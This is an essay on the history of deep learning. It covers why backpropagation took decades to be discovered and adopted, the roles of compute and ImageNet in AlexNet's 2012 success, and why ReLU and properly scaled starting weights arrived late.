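Widrow came close to a solution. In 1959 he and Marcian Hoff found a way to train a single unit by gradient descent, using the error in its weighted sum before thresholding. For hidden layers they used a rule of thumb. When the network gave a wrong answer, they adjusted the hidden units nearest their thresholds, to correct the answer with as little change as possible. The rule worked in small experiments, but they could not generalize it. The group did not lack ability, since Hoff went on to Intel, where he was credited with inventing the microprocessor.

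Rosenblatt had even more of the parts of backpropagation. In his 1962 book he analysed units with continuous outputs and described a "back-propagating" procedure for correcting errors, from which the modern method probably took its name. But his procedure used makeshift rules to guess what each hidden unit should have done, and he did not combine it with smooth units and the chain rule. Terrence Sejnowski, who built the first important application of backpropagation, told Olazaran that the mathematical difference between a sigmoid and a step is "like night to day", even though the two look very similar.

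This is good evidence of a real search, because able people knew about the problem for years and the missing piece was a small change to an assumption they had little reason to question. It is weaker evidence that the idea was hard to find in general, because control engineers, who already worked with smooth quantities, had arrived at the backward pass without a comparable struggle.

### *Perceptrons* and the end of the first wave

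In 1969 Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what networks with one trainable layer cannot do. The best-known example is exclusive-or, or XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a single switch computes XOR with weights $a$ and $b$ and threshold $t$. The switch must stay off when both inputs are 0, so $t$ is at least zero. It must turn on for either input alone, so $a$ and $b$ are each greater than $t$. Then $a + b$ is greater than $2t$, and therefore greater than $t$, so the switch wrongly turns on when both inputs are 1. A hidden unit that detects two 1s and turns the switch off would solve the problem.

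Minsky and Papert said little about networks with several trainable layers. Their "intuitive judgement" was that extending the perceptron in this way would be "sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem.

Olazaran found that much of the field had given up before the publication of Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons*, the book popularly blamed for killing it. By about 1966, Widrow had moved on to adaptive antennas, where a single trainable unit worked very well, and engineers at Bell Laboratories had begun to use the same method to clean up telephone signals. The SRI group had turned to building a robot called Shakey and hired one of Minsky's former students to teach them the programming language LISP. Minsky and Papert may have hastened these departures, since they had been making similar criticisms for years, but the people who left mainly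 said they were stuck.

Olazaran puts more weight on power and persuasion. He treats the book as the final push in a controversy that symbolic AI, the approach based on rules and symbols, won as its institutions grew. In the abstract of a later article, he says the rise of symbolic AI led to the official view that neural networks had been shown to be hopeless. Following a school of sociologists, he holds that the controversy itself establishes which side is technically superior, so technical superiority cannot explain who wins. His interviews don't seem to require such a strong claim. Widrow, for example, had a concrete technical failure on one project and a success on another, and he continued with the work that succeeded. Olazaran's account works better for the 1970s, when a solution existed and influential researchers did not want to reopen the question.

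Research slowed less outside the English-speaking world. *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (Schmidhuber, 2022) points out that in 1965 Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, working in Soviet Ukraine, published a way to train networks with many layers. They added one layer at a time, fitted it to the data by regression, and used separate data to remove units that did not help. A 1971 paper described an eight-layer network. Amari's work in Japan also came before *Perceptrons*, and Minsky and Papert did not cite it.

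The book may even have helped by making clear which problem mattered. In *Interview with David E. Rumelhart* (Anderson and Rosenfeld, 1993), Rumelhart said he had read the book and concluded that someone had to work out how to train more than one layer.

### Werbos and his thesis

Werbos got the idea for backpropagation from Sigmund Freud. In Freud's theory, if A causes B and B carries an emotional charge, some of the charge flows back to A. Werbos represented this charge as a derivative, which gave him a way to calculate how much each unit in a network contributed to an error.

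Around 1970 or 1971, Werbos took the idea to Minsky. He had read in a neurophysiology textbook that real neurons fire in volleys whose strength varies continuously, so he saw no reason to model them as switches. With smooth units, one could take derivatives and overcome the limits described in *Perceptrons*. Minsky turned him down, though Werbos has given different accounts of why. He told Olazaran that Minsky had called the work unpromising and insisted that every modeller knew neurons to be all-or-nothing. In Mind Matters News' *Dr. Paul Werbos* (2021), he recalled offering to make Minsky a co-author, and Minsky replying that the idea might be true but that the modellers would "kill" him for it.

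The refusal is well supported, because Minsky brought it up himself when Olazaran asked about something else. He remembered that someone had had the idea, and agreed at once when Olazaran suggested Werbos. Minsky still thought backpropagation was a poor discovery. He said it typically took 100,000 repetitions and could not learn anything difficult. He also expected it to get stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights where every small change increases the error even though a much better setting exists elsewhere.

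Werbos also met resistance at Harvard. He told Mind Matters News that he had shown the exact algorithm to Yu-Chi Ho, who said it would not work "in a million years". Ho and Bryson's 1969 control theory textbook contained a mathematically similar algorithm. If Werbos remembers the conversation correctly, someone could know the method in one field and fail to recognise its value in another.

The faculty asked for a proof, so Werbos wrote one. He also wrote a simpler paper that covered only pattern recognition in a multilayer network. Werbos says the faculty told him this time that it would work but was not substantial enough for a Harvard doctorate. The political scientist Karl Deutsch had a theory of nationalism that many graduate students had failed to turn into working mathematics, and he persuaded the other faculty that doing so would be enough for a degree. Werbos succeeded and received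 his doctorate in 1974 for a thesis that mentioned neural networks only in passing. He also built the method into statistical software at MIT, so its first users were people fitting economic models.

In about 1980, Werbos proposed a neural network project to an official named Charles Smith. Werbos says Smith told him that the idea was right but he was the wrong person, and then helped to fund Rumelhart's group. Rumelhart insisted that he had not heard of Werbos until well after 1986. Most of this story depends on Werbos's memory, and his accounts have varied. Two of his interviews differ on whether Ho sat on his thesis committee. But the publication record is consistent with the main point, since his explicit proposal for neural networks did not appear in print until 1982.

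### The inventors' own doubts

Rumelhart derived the method again in early 1982. He knew how to train a single layer of linear units with Widrow and Hoff's rule. He treated a network with several layers as if it were linear too, worked out the corrections, and then put the sigmoids back in. He realised only afterwards that the result was ordinary gradient descent.

Hinton told Rumelhart that backpropagation would not work. His first argument, taken from Rosenblatt's book, was that two hidden units with identical starting weights would receive identical corrections and so remain identical. Starting with random weights prevents this, and was already standard practice. Hinton then objected that the method would get stuck in local minima and so was not worth investigating. Finally, he tested whether a network trained this way would quickly relearn something it had partly forgotten, an obscure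 effect that interested him. The effect did not appear, and he lost interest in the method.

Hinton then worked with Sejnowski on the Boltzmann machine, a network of units that switch on and off at random. Its learning rule was elegant in theory, and a brain could plausibly carry it out, but it was extremely slow. Hinton spent more than a year trying to improve it before he went back to backpropagation in desperation. He asked his students to program it, but they refused, objecting that real neurons send each other bits and cannot send exact numbers. So he wrote the program himself over a weekend.

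Hinton nearly gave up on backpropagation after his first test, the encoder problem. In this problem, a network has eight inputs, exactly one of which is on at a time, and must reproduce them at eight outputs after passing them through three hidden units. A Boltzmann machine solves it by giving each input its own three-digit binary code, such as 011. Hinton looked at the weights in his new network, didn't find these codes, and decided that backpropagation was not much good after all. Then he saw that the error was zero. The network had solved the problem using hidden-unit values between 0 and 1, which a Boltzmann machine's binary units can't produce.

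Rumelhart had his own doubts about backpropagation. He prepared slides on it and on another method, competitive learning, for a meeting in 1983, and chose at the last minute to present competitive learning. Sejnowski tried backpropagation soon after Rumelhart showed it to him and found it about ten times as fast as the Boltzmann machine, so testing it was clearly practical in 1983.

These objections were reasonable. Theory could not rule out bad local minima, and picturing a three-dimensional landscape of hills and valleys suggests that they should be common. Only experiments could show that they were usually harmless. But for about three years, the people who would later make backpropagation famous had the method and computers that could run it, yet worked mostly on something else.

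A demonstration using family trees won over other researchers. In DeepLearning.AI's *Geoffrey Hinton interview*, Hinton explained that the network was trained on triples such as "Mary has mother Victoria" to predict the third word from the first two. After training, the hidden units represented a person's nationality, generation and branch of the family, although nobody had given the network these categories. Hinton guessed that *Nature* would ask the psychologist Stuart Sutherland to review the paper, and explained the result to him at length beforehand. He thinks this is why the journal accepted it.

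### Could a computer of 1970 have shown that it worked?

Minsky told Olazaran that in 1970 computers were "perhaps too slow and expensive" for backpropagation. Papert disagreed, writing in 1988 that the recent demonstrations "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He told Olazaran that anybody could have run them without much funding even in the 1960s. Papert was arguing that the new results were toys, and he admitted in *One AI or Many?*, an essay on The Daily Papert, that he was not neutral, but his claim about computing is easy to check.

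The table below assumes six operations per weight for each example. For the two smaller problems, it uses Minsky's discouraging figure of 100,000 repetitions, counting each as a full pass through the examples. The family-tree network had roughly 600 weights and trained for about 1,500 passes through 100 triples. The slow machine performs 10,000 operations per second and the fast one a million, a speed the best computers of the late 1960s could match or exceed.

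| Demonstration | Weights | Operations | Slow machine | Fast machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, two hidden units | 9 | 22 million | 36 minutes | 22 seconds |
| Encoder, 8–3–8 | 59 | 280 million | 8 hours | 5 minutes |
| Family trees | about 600 | 540 million | 15 hours | 9 minutes |

Calculating the sigmoids might double or triple the smaller figures, but that would not change the conclusion. Hinton recalled that the LISP workstation he used for the work in 1986 performed fewer than 100,000 operations per second. The fastest computers of 1970 were at least ten times faster.

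Early experiments are also more direct evidence than arithmetic that computers were powerful enough for a demonstration. Amari and Saito trained a network with two adjustable layers in 1967–68, on classes that a single layer could not separate. Ivakhnenko had a network with eight layers by 1971, and Werbos was running backpropagation itself on economic models a few years later.

The price of computing must have discouraged casual trials of backpropagation, even though any single run was affordable. Schmidhuber estimates that computing became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985. By then the richer laboratories had desktop machines, and Hinton could spend a weekend, at almost no cost, on a method he didn't believe in. In 1970 he would have had to ask for time on a shared machine, and Werbos took computer courses at Harvard partly for the computer time that came with them. A trial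 could also take several runs, because a newcomer to backpropagation has to find workable starting weights and step sizes, and the first run often fails.

Training a network to compute XOR in 1970 might not have impressed anyone, because everyone already knew that a network with a hidden unit could do it if a person set the weights. Minsky saw no sign that the method would learn anything difficult, and with the computers and data of the time he would have been right for years. The family trees experiment might have impressed people more, because the network found features that nobody had put in. But someone would have had to think of that experiment, and Hinton and his colleagues took several years to do so after they had the method.

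### How much of it was luck?

The failure of the 1960s may have been bad luck. The three American groups each worked on hidden layers for roughly five years, or 15 group-years in total. If each group had a 10% chance per year of trying smooth units together with the chain rule, the probability that all three would miss it is $0.9^{15}$, or about 21%. With a 20% chance per year, the probability is 3.5%. So all three groups could plausibly have missed an idea that would take one group ten years to find, on average.

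That calculation wrongly treats the groups as independent. They all pictured a neuron the same way, and this kept them from seeing the same solution. If they behaved more like one group than three, there were only about five independent chances to find the idea, and even with a 20% chance each year, the probability of missing it is 33%. Bad luck is then a reasonable explanation, but much of that luck came from one assumption about neurons that they had all inherited. That assumption also explains why Minsky, Hinton's students and others kept rejecting the method after they had seen it, which chance alone does not.

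In the 1980s, by contrast, Rumelhart, Parker and LeCun all reached the method within about three years. Faster computers can't have helped them much with the derivation, which can be done by hand on a single page. But by then smooth units were familiar from work such as Hinton's, more people had returned to neural networks, and *Perceptrons* had made clear what to look for. The idea was evidently not hard to find once those conditions held.

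The delay in conceiving backpropagation was fairly short. Control engineers had the core of the method by 1962. Neural network researchers recognised their problem by 1961 at the latest, Amari had a less efficient solution in 1967, and Werbos had backpropagation by about 1971. A small number of people therefore searched for six to ten years, and most of them had stopped halfway through. This shows that intelligent researchers can overlook a simple combination of known parts for years, but it gives no reason to think that a larger field, or one in closer touch with control theory, would have needed decades.

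The longer delay was in adoption. No further discovery was needed between 1971 and 1986, and a computer that could run the decisive experiments was available throughout. Expensive computing probably accounts for some of those 15 years, since it discouraged people from testing an idea they doubted. Neglect accounts for more, and it lasted until Hinton had exhausted his preferred method. Even the *Nature* paper settled whether backpropagation worked only for networks with a few layers. Schmidhuber dates general acceptance of plain backpropagation for deep networks to about 2010, four decades after Linnainmaa's thesis.

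## Why did backpropagation not win until 2012?

Backpropagation was already known by 1986, but it took another 26 years to become the standard way to build computer vision systems. MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) attributes the delay to computing power. The period is a kind of natural experiment, because the main idea stayed the same while computers and datasets grew. The experiment is imperfect because researchers also found several smaller ideas during that time.

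Backpropagation had some early commercial success. By the mid-1990s, banks were using Yann LeCun's networks to process checks, and Understanding AI repeats an estimate that the networks at one point read more than 10% of the checks deposited in the United States. But they did not work well on larger, more complicated images. By the late 1990s most machine learning researchers had moved to support vector machines, which learn a single layer of weights on top of fixed features.

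### The 1989 digit reader, run again in 2022

LeCun's check readers grew out of a network described in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989). The network had about 1,000 units and 9,760 weights. It trained for three days on a Sun workstation, using 7,291 images of digits from American mail, each 16 by 16 pixels. It then misread 5% of 2,007 new digits.

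It was a convolutional network, which slides a small window of weights across the image and applies the same weights at every position. A pen stroke looks much the same wherever it falls, so the network doesn't have to learn it separately for each place. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) describe a closely related design in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, in which 98,442 connections shared 2,578 weights. They wanted few weights because a network with many weights and few examples tends to fit those examples without learning anything that carries over to new ones.

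*Nature of progress in Deep Learning* describes how Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network in 2022, partly as a case study of how the field advances. The original images seem to be lost, so he used shrunken digits from MNIST, a larger and later collection. The original training run took three days, while his laptop took about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times as fast. He then added modern techniques one after another, and separately tried a larger training set.

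| Version | Training images | Errors on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, 1989 | 7,291 | 102 |
| Karpathy's copy | 7,291 | 82 |
| With a modern error measure | 7,291 | 87 |
| And a modern rule for choosing step sizes | 7,291 | 72 |
| And training images shifted by up to one pixel | 7,291 | 43 |
| And dropout and ReLU | 7,291 | 32 |
| The plain copy with more data | 50,000 | 54 |
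| All the changes with more data | 50,000 | 24 |

Dropout switches off some units at random during training, so that no unit can depend too much on particular others. Together, the modern techniques removed about 60% of the copy's errors without any new data. Using seven times as much data instead removed about a third.

The techniques would have been feasible in 1989. The best version on the old data needed almost four times as much training, or nearly 12 days on the Sun workstation. Training on the extra data would have taken longer, because Karpathy made 100 passes through 50,000 images, about 30 times the original amount of work. That would have been three months on the Sun, and someone would also have had to be paid to label the digits.

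On this task, then, better ideas would have improved results on the machines of the day, as one would expect if the obstacle was neglect or the difficulty of finding those ideas. The most useful change was also the least sophisticated. Shifting the images by a pixel, and training for more passes to take advantage of the variety, removed 29 errors. A group with one workstation could have run about 120 three-day trials a year, which seems enough to find a trick like that. But Karpathy already knew which tricks to try, and could run nearly 3,000 trials in the time LeCun's group needed for one.

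But one small task can't settle the question. Karpathy tested every change on the same 2,007 digits, and a difference of ten errors, such as the one between 82 and 72, could easily be chance. The bigger problem is that a tiny network doesn't show the value of ideas that matter in large ones. Replacing the old activation function with ReLU made no substantial difference by itself, and Karpathy thought residual connections become relevant only in much larger models. After a few changes he ran out of ideas that helped, and he concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would soon have needed a bigger computer.

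### Plain networks on graphics cards

The extra computing power came from chips made for video games. An ordinary processor carries out instructions more or less one after another. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, performs the same simple operation on many numbers at once, because a game has to color millions of pixels many times a second. This also suits neural networks, since each layer is a large batch of multiplications that don't depend on each other. Programmers at first had to write their calculations as graphics operations, and a few did so for neural networks around 2005, with modest gains. In 2007 the chipmaker Nvidia released CUDA, which let them write ordinary programs for its GPUs.

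Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, used one such card to test whether deep networks really failed to learn or just needed more training. Their networks were deliberately old-fashioned, with no convolution, no ReLU, and small random starting weights. Before every pass, however, the program distorted the training digits anew by rotating them, stretching them and imitating the wobble of a hand, so the network almost never trained on the same image twice.

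Their best network misclassified 35 of MNIST's 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. The previous record, from a more complicated method, was 0.39%. Among the four networks that narrowed towards the output, the error fell steadily with size, from 0.49% with 1.3 million weights to 0.35% with 12.1 million. A network with nine hidden layers of equal size did worse than the best one, so extra layers alone did not explain the result.

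The best network trained for 114.5 hours, nearly five days. The card was about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor, so the same run without it would have taken more than six months. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms. That is a fair reading of their experiment, but ideas also helped. The hand-wobble distortions dated only from 2003. Their range of starting weights, ±0.05, also happened to suit layers of about 1,000 units, keeping signals roughly the same size from one layer to the next.

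Researchers could have achieved a less impressive version of this result earlier. Networks of this kind got below 1% error within two hours on the graphics card, which would have taken at most 80 hours on an ordinary processor of the time. By the paper's estimate, processors were at least 20 times slower when researchers first tried neural networks on MNIST, around 1998, so the same training would have taken a little over two months. The result would not have set a record, and nobody seems to have thought it worth the time, but it might have shown sceptics that backpropagation could train a deep, plain network.

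### ImageNet and AlexNet

A record result on MNIST did not impress researchers who worked on photographs. Jitendra Malik, a prominent computer vision researcher, has recalled that his field regarded MNIST as a toy dataset. He was one of the sceptics, and he told Geoffrey Hinton that convincing them would take results on the real images they used. In Malik's view, even the more realistic datasets of the time were too small to train a large network.

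ImageNet, with 14 million images, was large enough. Fei-Fei Li wanted pictures of every common kind of object, and found 22,000 suitable nouns in a database of English words. Her earlier collection had 9,000 images, which she had checked herself over a few months. She and her student Jia Deng calculated that a team of Princeton undergraduates would take more than 18 years to choose and label the new ones. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people all over the world for small tasks, cut this to two years. Three people looked at each image in the finished collection.

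Li published ImageNet in 2009 and turned part of it into an annual contest the next year. Support vector machines won the first two contests, with little improvement from the first to the second. According to Understanding AI, Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the entry that won the third round of the contest, now known as AlexNet. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as wrong if the right label was not among the program's five best guesses. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, and the runner-up's was 26.2%. The winning entry averaged seven networks, two of which had first been trained on the whole of ImageNet, but a single network still achieved 18.2%.

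AlexNet was a convolutional network like LeCun's, with eight layers and 60 million weights. It trained on 1.2 million photographs, going through them about 90 times, which took five to six days on two gaming graphics cards. The layer sizes in the paper imply about 700 million multiplications per photograph, compared with 64,000 per digit in 1989. Training AlexNet took roughly seven million times as much calculation as training the digit reader, and would have taken the 1989 workstation about 60,000 years.

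It is hard to say how much of the victory came from ideas and how much from compute, because the main benefit of some techniques was that they let the team use more compute. The team removed some of its refinements to measure their value, and most made little difference. One way of normalising the units' outputs cut the error by 1.2 percentage points, and letting neighbouring summary regions overlap cut it by 0.3, while the single network led the runner-up by 8 points. Other techniques made the network's size possible. Without random cropping of the photographs, the network fitted its training data too closely, and the team would have had to use a much smaller one. Dropout, which was very new, addressed the same problem, and ReLU made training several times faster.

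Computer vision switched to neural networks within a year or two. Malik remembered that people at first doubted the result would hold for other tasks or in other laboratories, then tested it themselves. This makes the earlier scepticism look like an honest demand for evidence. Other episodes are harder to excuse. In his Turing Award lecture, transcribed as *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*, Hinton said that the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun's group even though its system beat the best existing one. One reviewer objected that the paper said nothing about vision because the network had learned everything.

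### Hinton's list of mistakes

Hinton's course lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation* gives three reasons why backpropagation failed in the 1990s: computers were thousands of times too slow, labelled datasets were hundreds of times too small, and researchers started their networks with weights that were too small, so the error signal faded as it passed back through the layers. Course slides from the University of Waterloo credit Hinton with a version in which computers were millions of times too slow and datasets thousands of times too small. That version adds a fourth reason, that researchers used the wrong type of nonlinearity (activation function).

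The numbers are evidently not measurements, though they may refer to different starting dates. AlexNet's two GPUs were about four million times as fast as the 1989 workstation, and its training set had about 165 times as many images as the 1989 set.

Two items on the list are about resources, and the other two are ideas that someone could have tried on an old computer. The list therefore supports both explanations of the delay. Hinton leans towards resources. In his Turing lecture, he mentions a few technical advances from 2005 to 2009, including ReLU and pre-training (a method of setting the starting weights), but names compute as the deciding factor. In an epilogue to the 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper, though, he and his co-authors call Li's dataset the essential missing ingredient.

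Comparing the successes gives a rough idea of what the main obstacle had been. In 2009 two of Hinton's students used GPUs and pre-trained starting weights to train a speech recogniser that slightly beat the best existing system. Cireşan's digit networks used neither pre-training nor ReLU. AlexNet used ReLU and dropout but no pre-training. None of these new techniques was used in all three, whereas backpropagation, several layers and GPUs were. Each network may still have needed particular techniques for its task. But three different recipes succeeded within about three years, soon after GPUs became easy to program, which is what one would expect if the main obstacle had been compute.

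Leading researchers of the 1990s did not see backpropagation's limitation as a practical one. In a course lecture, Hinton describes a 1995 bet between Larry Jackel, who helped build the digit reader, and Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theory of why big networks trained with backpropagation worked. Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody would be using them. Both lost, and Hinton says the limitation had been practical all along.

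### How small computers favour the wrong methods

Slow computers delay an idea directly, and they also influence what researchers choose to work on. Suppose a hand-designed vision system has a 30% error rate and a learned one has 45%, and each tenfold increase in compute takes 1 point off the first figure and 5 points off the second. The learned system catches up only after compute has grown about 5,600-fold. Cireşan and colleagues estimate that computing power per euro grows 100- to 1,000-fold per decade, and at the lower rate this would take nearly 19 years. A doctoral student who compared the methods over four years would see the gap shrink from 15 points to about 12, and would sensibly choose the hand-designed one.

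In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, argues that this pattern occurs throughout AI. He says researchers treat the available compute as fixed because a typical project ends before faster computers can transform the field. They therefore build their own knowledge into their systems, which helps at first but then stops improving results. Later, a general method that can use far more compute overtakes these systems. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. In the 1970s, statistical methods that did much more computation were already beating speech recognition systems built on expert knowledge of words and vocal tracts.

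The ImageNet results fit the plateau quite well. On the 2010 contest's images, the older methods' best published error fell from 28.2% to 25.7% in about two years, and AlexNet then reached 17.0%. But Sutton chose four fields in which the general method won, so we can't tell from his essay how often a method that performs poorly on a small computer still performs poorly on a large one. Convolution is also a form of built-in knowledge about images, as Sutton acknowledges, and Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that their network needed a lot of prior knowledge to make up for the data they lacked.

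The type of computer matters as well as its speed. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying large tables of numbers, which is slow on ordinary processors because they can fetch only a limited amount of data from memory at a time. Companies and laboratories built special machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but many of these were suited to the logic programs that dominated AI at the time. The chips built for neural networks did not last, because new designs were expensive and had no mass market to fund them. The programming languages LISP and Prolog were also better suited to rules than to neural networks.

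Networks with many layers could be trained on ordinary processors, although Sara Hooker says this was impossible. Cireşan's best network would have taken one processor about six months, a discouragingly long time. Hooker's own best example is about the expense of training. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same job with four GPUs and two ordinary cores. GPUs made such experiments cheap enough for people without access to a company's data centre.

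Fast training mattered because researchers needed to run many trials. According to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, testing one change to a leading network on 60,000 examples in 1993 could take three weeks. To save time, researchers compared designs on small subsets of the data and assumed that the best design there would also be best on the full set, which was often untrue. This would have led them away from the designs that benefit most from more data.

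### Could a large institution have paid for a bigger trial sooner?

Three weeks was a long time for a university group with one workstation, but governments and large companies owned much faster machines. Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. BlueGene/L, the fastest computer of 2005, could in principle have done it in half an hour. Splitting a network across thousands of processors wastes much of their speed, but even at 1% efficiency the run would have taken only two days.

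A rich sponsor could also have paid for labelled photographs. The 18-year estimate was for labelling all 14 million images in ImageNet, but AlexNet's contest entry relied mainly on 1.2 million of them. At the same pace, the undergraduates could have labelled that many in about a year and a half, and a larger team would have been quicker. On this view, the seven-year delay from 2005 to 2012 happened because institutions that could have afforded the experiment neglected it.

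Gwern's answer is that nobody could have found the right techniques without many failed prototypes. A hundred trial runs at 1% efficiency would have occupied BlueGene/L for more than six months, about a tenth of its useful life if that was five years. Krizhevsky's two $500 cards could do a hundred runs in a year and a half. A sponsor in 2005 would have had to commit that much of the world's fastest computer's life to a method that most experts had abandoned, with no good evidence that a larger version would do better. Smaller trials could have supplied some of that evidence, as the digit networks later did, and would have cost far less.

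Karpathy asked what could have brought AlexNet forward by ten years and could not think of any single thing. He gave much of the credit to the engineers who made chips faster and hard drives larger, and to those who built image search, Mechanical Turk and CUDA. The further before 2005 the sponsor started, the less there would have been to work with. At the growth rate Cireşan and colleagues give, the same money in 1995 would have bought a machine 100 to 1,000 times slower, so one run would have taken between six months and five years at the same efficiency. The web of 1995 also had far fewer photographs to label. A determined sponsor might have saved about seven of the 26 years, and perhaps a few more with good luck in the early trials.

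## Why did max(0, x) and careful starting weights come so late?

Two of the mistakes on Hinton's list were starting weights that were too small and the wrong activation function. Correcting either takes one line of code, which anyone with a workstation could have written in 1986. If clever people can take decades to settle on a simple improvement, this part of AI's history should show it.

### How the error signal fades

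In a chain with one unit per layer, each layer contributes two factors to the backward pass: its weight and the slope of its activation function. The sigmoid's slope, $h(1-h)$, can never exceed 0.25, its value when the unit's output $h$ is 0.5. If the weights are all 1, a signal that passes back through ten sigmoid layers shrinks to at most

$$0.25^{10} \approx 0.00000095$$

or about one millionth of its original size. The weights near the input then hardly move, while those near the output learn normally. Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, analysed this vanishing gradient problem in his diploma thesis of 1991, which he wrote in German.

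Larger weights do not easily fix this. A weight of 4 would cancel the factor of 0.25, but it also makes the sums larger, and the sigmoid is nearly flat far from zero. If the incoming value is 1, the sum is 4 and the slope there is only 0.018. The signal still shrinks to 4 × 0.018, or about 7%, of its size at each layer.

ReLU has a slope of 1 whenever its sum is positive, so ten active ReLUs in a row pass the signal back unchanged. An inactive ReLU has a slope of zero and blocks the signal. But in a new network, about half of a layer's many units are active for any one example, so the signal gets through by other paths.

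Many researchers in the 1990s used the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, as a compromise. Like the sigmoid, it is an S-shaped curve, but it runs from −1 to 1 and its slope reaches 1 at zero. A tanh network keeps its error signal as long as the weighted sums entering its units stay small, and whether they are small at the start of training depends on the initial weights.

### The right size for a starting weight

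Suppose that a unit has $n$ inputs whose average square is $q$, and that a program draws its weights independently from a distribution with mean zero and variance $v$. The unit's sum is $s = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$. Squaring it produces terms like $w_1^2x_1^2$ and cross terms like $w_1w_2x_1x_2$. The cross terms average to zero, because each weight is as likely to be negative as positive. The $n$ squared terms average $vq$ each, so

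$$E[s^2] = n\,v\,q$$

The signal keeps its typical size from one layer to the next only if $nv = 1$, so the variance should be $1/n$ and the standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$.

With 100 inputs per unit, the right standard deviation of the starting weights is 0.1. If it is 1, each layer makes the sums ten times larger, and without an activation function to limit them, they would be ten billion times too large after ten layers. If it is 0.01, they shrink by the same factor. The same reasoning applies to the backward pass, with $n$ replaced by the number of units that each unit feeds. Fleuret explains in *Parameter initialization* that the aim is for all layers to learn at the same rate, with none reaching the flat part of its activation function before the others.

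With ReLU, the starting weights need a variance of $2/n$, because ReLU sets half of the sums to zero and so halves their average square. With a variance of $1/n$, the signal would shrink by a factor of 1.4 per layer, which is harmless with one hidden layer but compounds to a factor of about 33,000 over 30 layers.

### Two tricks that were not late

In the If Anyone Builds It supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares date the scaling of starting weights to six decades after McCulloch and Pitts proposed their artificial neurons in 1943, which would place it in the 2000s. The best-known version is from 2010, when Glorot and Bengio's *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* measured how signals and gradients change from layer to layer and proposed a scheme that made training substantially faster.

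But the rule is much older. Léon Bottou used it in 1988, only two years after the 1986 *Nature* paper, when he drew each weight from an interval proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ to train speech-recognition networks. *High Order and Multilayer Perceptron Initialization*, a 1994 technical report by Thimm and Fiesler, lists several other schemes with the same factor. Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues recommended a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$ in *Efficient Backprop* (1998), a collection of practical tricks that began as a 1996 workshop talk.

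Yudkowsky and Soares also say that, to their knowledge, work by Hinton in 2012 was the first to take larger steps when tiny gradients keep pointing the same way. Hinton's method, RMSprop, divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. A constant gradient therefore becomes 1, whether it is 0.0001 or 100.

This trick was not new either. In 1988, Robert Jacobs published delta-bar-delta, which gives every weight its own step size. The step grows by a fixed amount while the gradient has the same sign as its recent average, and shrinks by a fixed proportion when the signs differ. Rprop, which Martin Riedmiller and Heinrich Braun published in 1993, uses only the gradient's sign. The step typically grows by 20% each time the sign stays the same and halves when it changes. After 20 increases in a row, the step is about 38 times as long.

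Hinton presented RMSprop as a version of Rprop for small random batches of examples. Suppose a weight's gradient is 0.1 on nine batches and −0.9 on the tenth. The gradients cancel, so the weight should stay where it is, but Rprop would move it nine times one way and only once the other. This flaw is serious only when the dataset is too large to go through before every step. Hinton's 2012 addition was therefore a response to big datasets, and few people had needed it earlier.

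Two of Yudkowsky and Soares's three examples have the wrong dates, and someone had the basic trick for each within two years of 1986. Their broader point is still partly right, because the published solution helped the field little. Hinton still counted badly sized starting weights among the main reasons backpropagation failed in the 1990s, and Glorot and Bengio had to work the problem out again in 2010.

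Thimm and Fiesler's experiments suggest that the rule made so little impression because it was tested on networks too shallow to show its value. They used several months of workstation time to compare starting weights on eight datasets, including sunspot counts, Italian wines and handwritten digits. Their ordinary networks had one hidden layer. Weights that were too large could stop a network from learning, while weights that were too small did less harm. But the results could neither confirm nor reject the idea that weights should shrink as the number of inputs grows, and a single fixed variance did nearly as well as the more complicated schemes. The derivation predicts this for one hidden layer, where a wrong scale takes effect once instead of ten times.

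### Forty years in print

ReLU is a better example for Yudkowsky and Soares. Kunihiko Fukushima took the function from studies of the cat's visual cortex, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). In 1980 he built the neocognitron, a layered network that anticipated the convolutional design. But he did not use backpropagation. He set the weights of his 1969 network by hand, and the neocognitron learned without an error signal, so he had no use for ReLU's convenient slope. LeCun's group later used backpropagation to train a network with a similar layout, but with tanh units instead of ReLU.

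Others came close too. Paul Werbos's early proposals for backpropagation included piecewise-linear units, whose graphs consist of straight segments. In a 1990 scheme that Thimm and Fiesler describe, Derrick Nguyen and Bernard Widrow approximated the usual S-shaped curve with straight segments to calculate good starting weights. They then used those weights to start a network that kept the smooth curve.

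Neuroscientists, meanwhile, routinely used max(0, x). *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) traces its use in neuroscience to at least 1995 and notes that one paper from 2000 used it without citing anyone, as if every reader knew it. A neighbouring field already had what AI researchers needed, as control theory did in the case of backpropagation.

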